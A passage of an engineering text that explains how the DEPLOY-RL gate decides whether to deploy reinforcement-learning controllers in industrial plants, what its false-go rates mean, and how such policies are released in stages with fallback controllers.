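The first term favours conditions near the boundary, and the second favours conditions with uncertain predictions. The weight $w(x)$ is large for conditions that are likely under the contract, and $\gamma_t$ (unrelated to the discount factor) increases during the search. Suppose the predictions for two conditions are equally uncertain, but one has a predicted score of 0.81 and a weight of 0.2, while the other has a predicted score of 0.85 and a weight of 2. The search picks the second condition because an error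 there would affect the plant more often.

The second stage estimates risk from the search results. A small neural network maps a summary of the boundary to a predicted risk $\hat p$. Jang and colleagues calibrate it on 500 other policies, which they test in fresh scenarios from the contract. Each safe policy gets an error of 0, and each unsafe one gets $1 - \hat p$, so an unsafe policy with a predicted risk near 0 has an error near 1. They use the 451st smallest error, which about 10% of the policies exceed, as a margin $q$.

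The third stage compares the prediction with the 5% limit. With $q = 0.02$, the rule works as follows.

- A predicted risk of 0.02 becomes 0.04 with the margin, so the decision is to deploy.
- A predicted risk of 0.08 is over the limit by itself, so the decision is to reject.
- A predicted risk of 0.04 is within the limit but becomes 0.06 with the margin. The method abstains, and the fallback controller keeps control.

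The rule is sensitive to $q$. If fewer than about 10% of the calibration policies have a positive error, $q$ is zero and the method never abstains. If $q$ exceeds 0.05, the method can never deploy a policy.

### What the false-go rates mean

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process. Their main measure is the false-go rate, the share of deployed policies that turn out to be unsafe. In the main comparison, it was 4.4% for DEPLOY-RL and 8.6% for the best rival gate, which used an ensemble of neural networks. DEPLOY-RL also reached a firm decision on 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8% for the rival.

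A second comparison adjusted every gate to decide on 85% of policies. DEPLOY-RL then had a false-go rate of 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for the next-best gate, a boundary search that does not use the contract. This comparison probably gives the fairer estimate of the improvement. In tests that removed one part at a time, removing abstention increased the false-go rate the most, to 16.4%.

Under the theorem behind the method, the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe is at most 10%, which is different from the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. Out of 1,000 candidate policies, up to 100 could be both unsafe and deployed. Those 100 would be 12.5% of the deployed policies if the gate deployed 800, and half if it deployed 200. The 4.4% is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

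The theorem also requires the new policy to come from the same pool as the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations. An engineer who trains 50 policies and submits only the one with the highest reward breaks this condition, because that policy may have scored well by exploiting the simulator.

All the tests were in simulation, and the results depended heavily on how closely the contract matched actual conditions. With a 10% mismatch, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%. With a 30% mismatch, it was 19.4%, or 9.2% if the method kept recalibrating on recent data. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the simulator's accuracy, recalibrating, and running the policy in shadow mode before it takes control.

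### Releasing the policy in stages

A staged release gives the policy more authority as evidence accumulates. After offline evaluation and simulated stress tests, an operator might use five stages.

| Stage | Who controls the plant | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware test | Nobody, or a test rig | Timing, units, lost signals and handover | Behaviour of the full plant |
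| Shadow mode | Existing controller | Real noise, missing data and unfamiliar states | Effects of the policy's actions |
| Operator approval | Operator, with the policy's advice | Effects of accepted actions | Effects of rejected actions |
| Limited authority | Policy, within a narrow range | Closed-loop behaviour over days or weeks | Wider settings and rare events |
| Full authority with fallback | Policy, with a backup | Long-term performance, wear and seasons | Failures too rare to have occurred |

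A hardware test connects the policy to the plant's real control computer, with a simulator or a small rig in place of the plant. It can catch a temperature sent in the wrong unit or a command that arrives a cycle late. Using the same software for simulation and operation also removes one source of error. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, presents a Python framework for this purpose and demonstrates it on an industrial energy system.

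In shadow mode, the policy receives live measurements and calculates actions, but the existing controller runs the plant. Engineers can count how often the policy proposes an action outside its limits or far from the training data, but they cannot see what those actions would have caused. Because the existing controller determines which states the plant visits, shadow mode also cannot show whether the policy would let the plant drift towards the limit over several hours.

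Operator approval provides the first evidence of the policy's effects on the real system. Operators accept the proposals that look sensible to them, so a good record at this stage may partly reflect their judgement. Their refusals can reveal limits that nobody wrote down. Lademann and colleagues expect operators to be wary of a policy that behaves very differently from the familiar controller, even if it performs well. Operators can approve decisions made every few minutes or hours, but not those of a radio scheduler that acts every millisecond.

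A policy with limited authority acts by itself, but only within a small range, on one unit, or during staffed shifts. The Darmstadt policy's authority was limited differently. It decided which equipment ran and at what setpoint, while the plant's local controllers still handled pumps, valves and temperature loops. Alternating days between the policy and the old controller, as in the live cooling trials, also gives a fair estimate of the savings.

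The fallback has to take over in time, as a recovery policy does, and its trigger has to match what the plant needs. At Darmstadt, the rule-based controller took over in production mode if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range from 45 °C to 85 °C, but the supply target was 70 °C at the top. The fallback therefore protected the equipment better than the supply, because the policy could deliver water several degrees too cold without triggering it.

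A reliable fallback controller can also hide a bad policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a learner may come to rely on a safety controller unless it is also given the constraints. Counting each intervention as a cost during training discourages this. After deployment, the number of interventions per week is a useful measure of how much the policy still relies on the fallback.

The backup controller needs testing as well. In the DEPLOY-RL experiments, a robust MPC, the type of controller used as the fallback, had a false-go rate of 11.2% on its own. A PID controller can also fail at handover. If its accumulated error kept growing while the learned policy was in charge, heating may jump suddenly when the PID takes over. Engineers prevent this by setting the accumulated error so that the PID's first output matches the policy's last one, and they can test the fix with a planned handover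 during a quiet shift.
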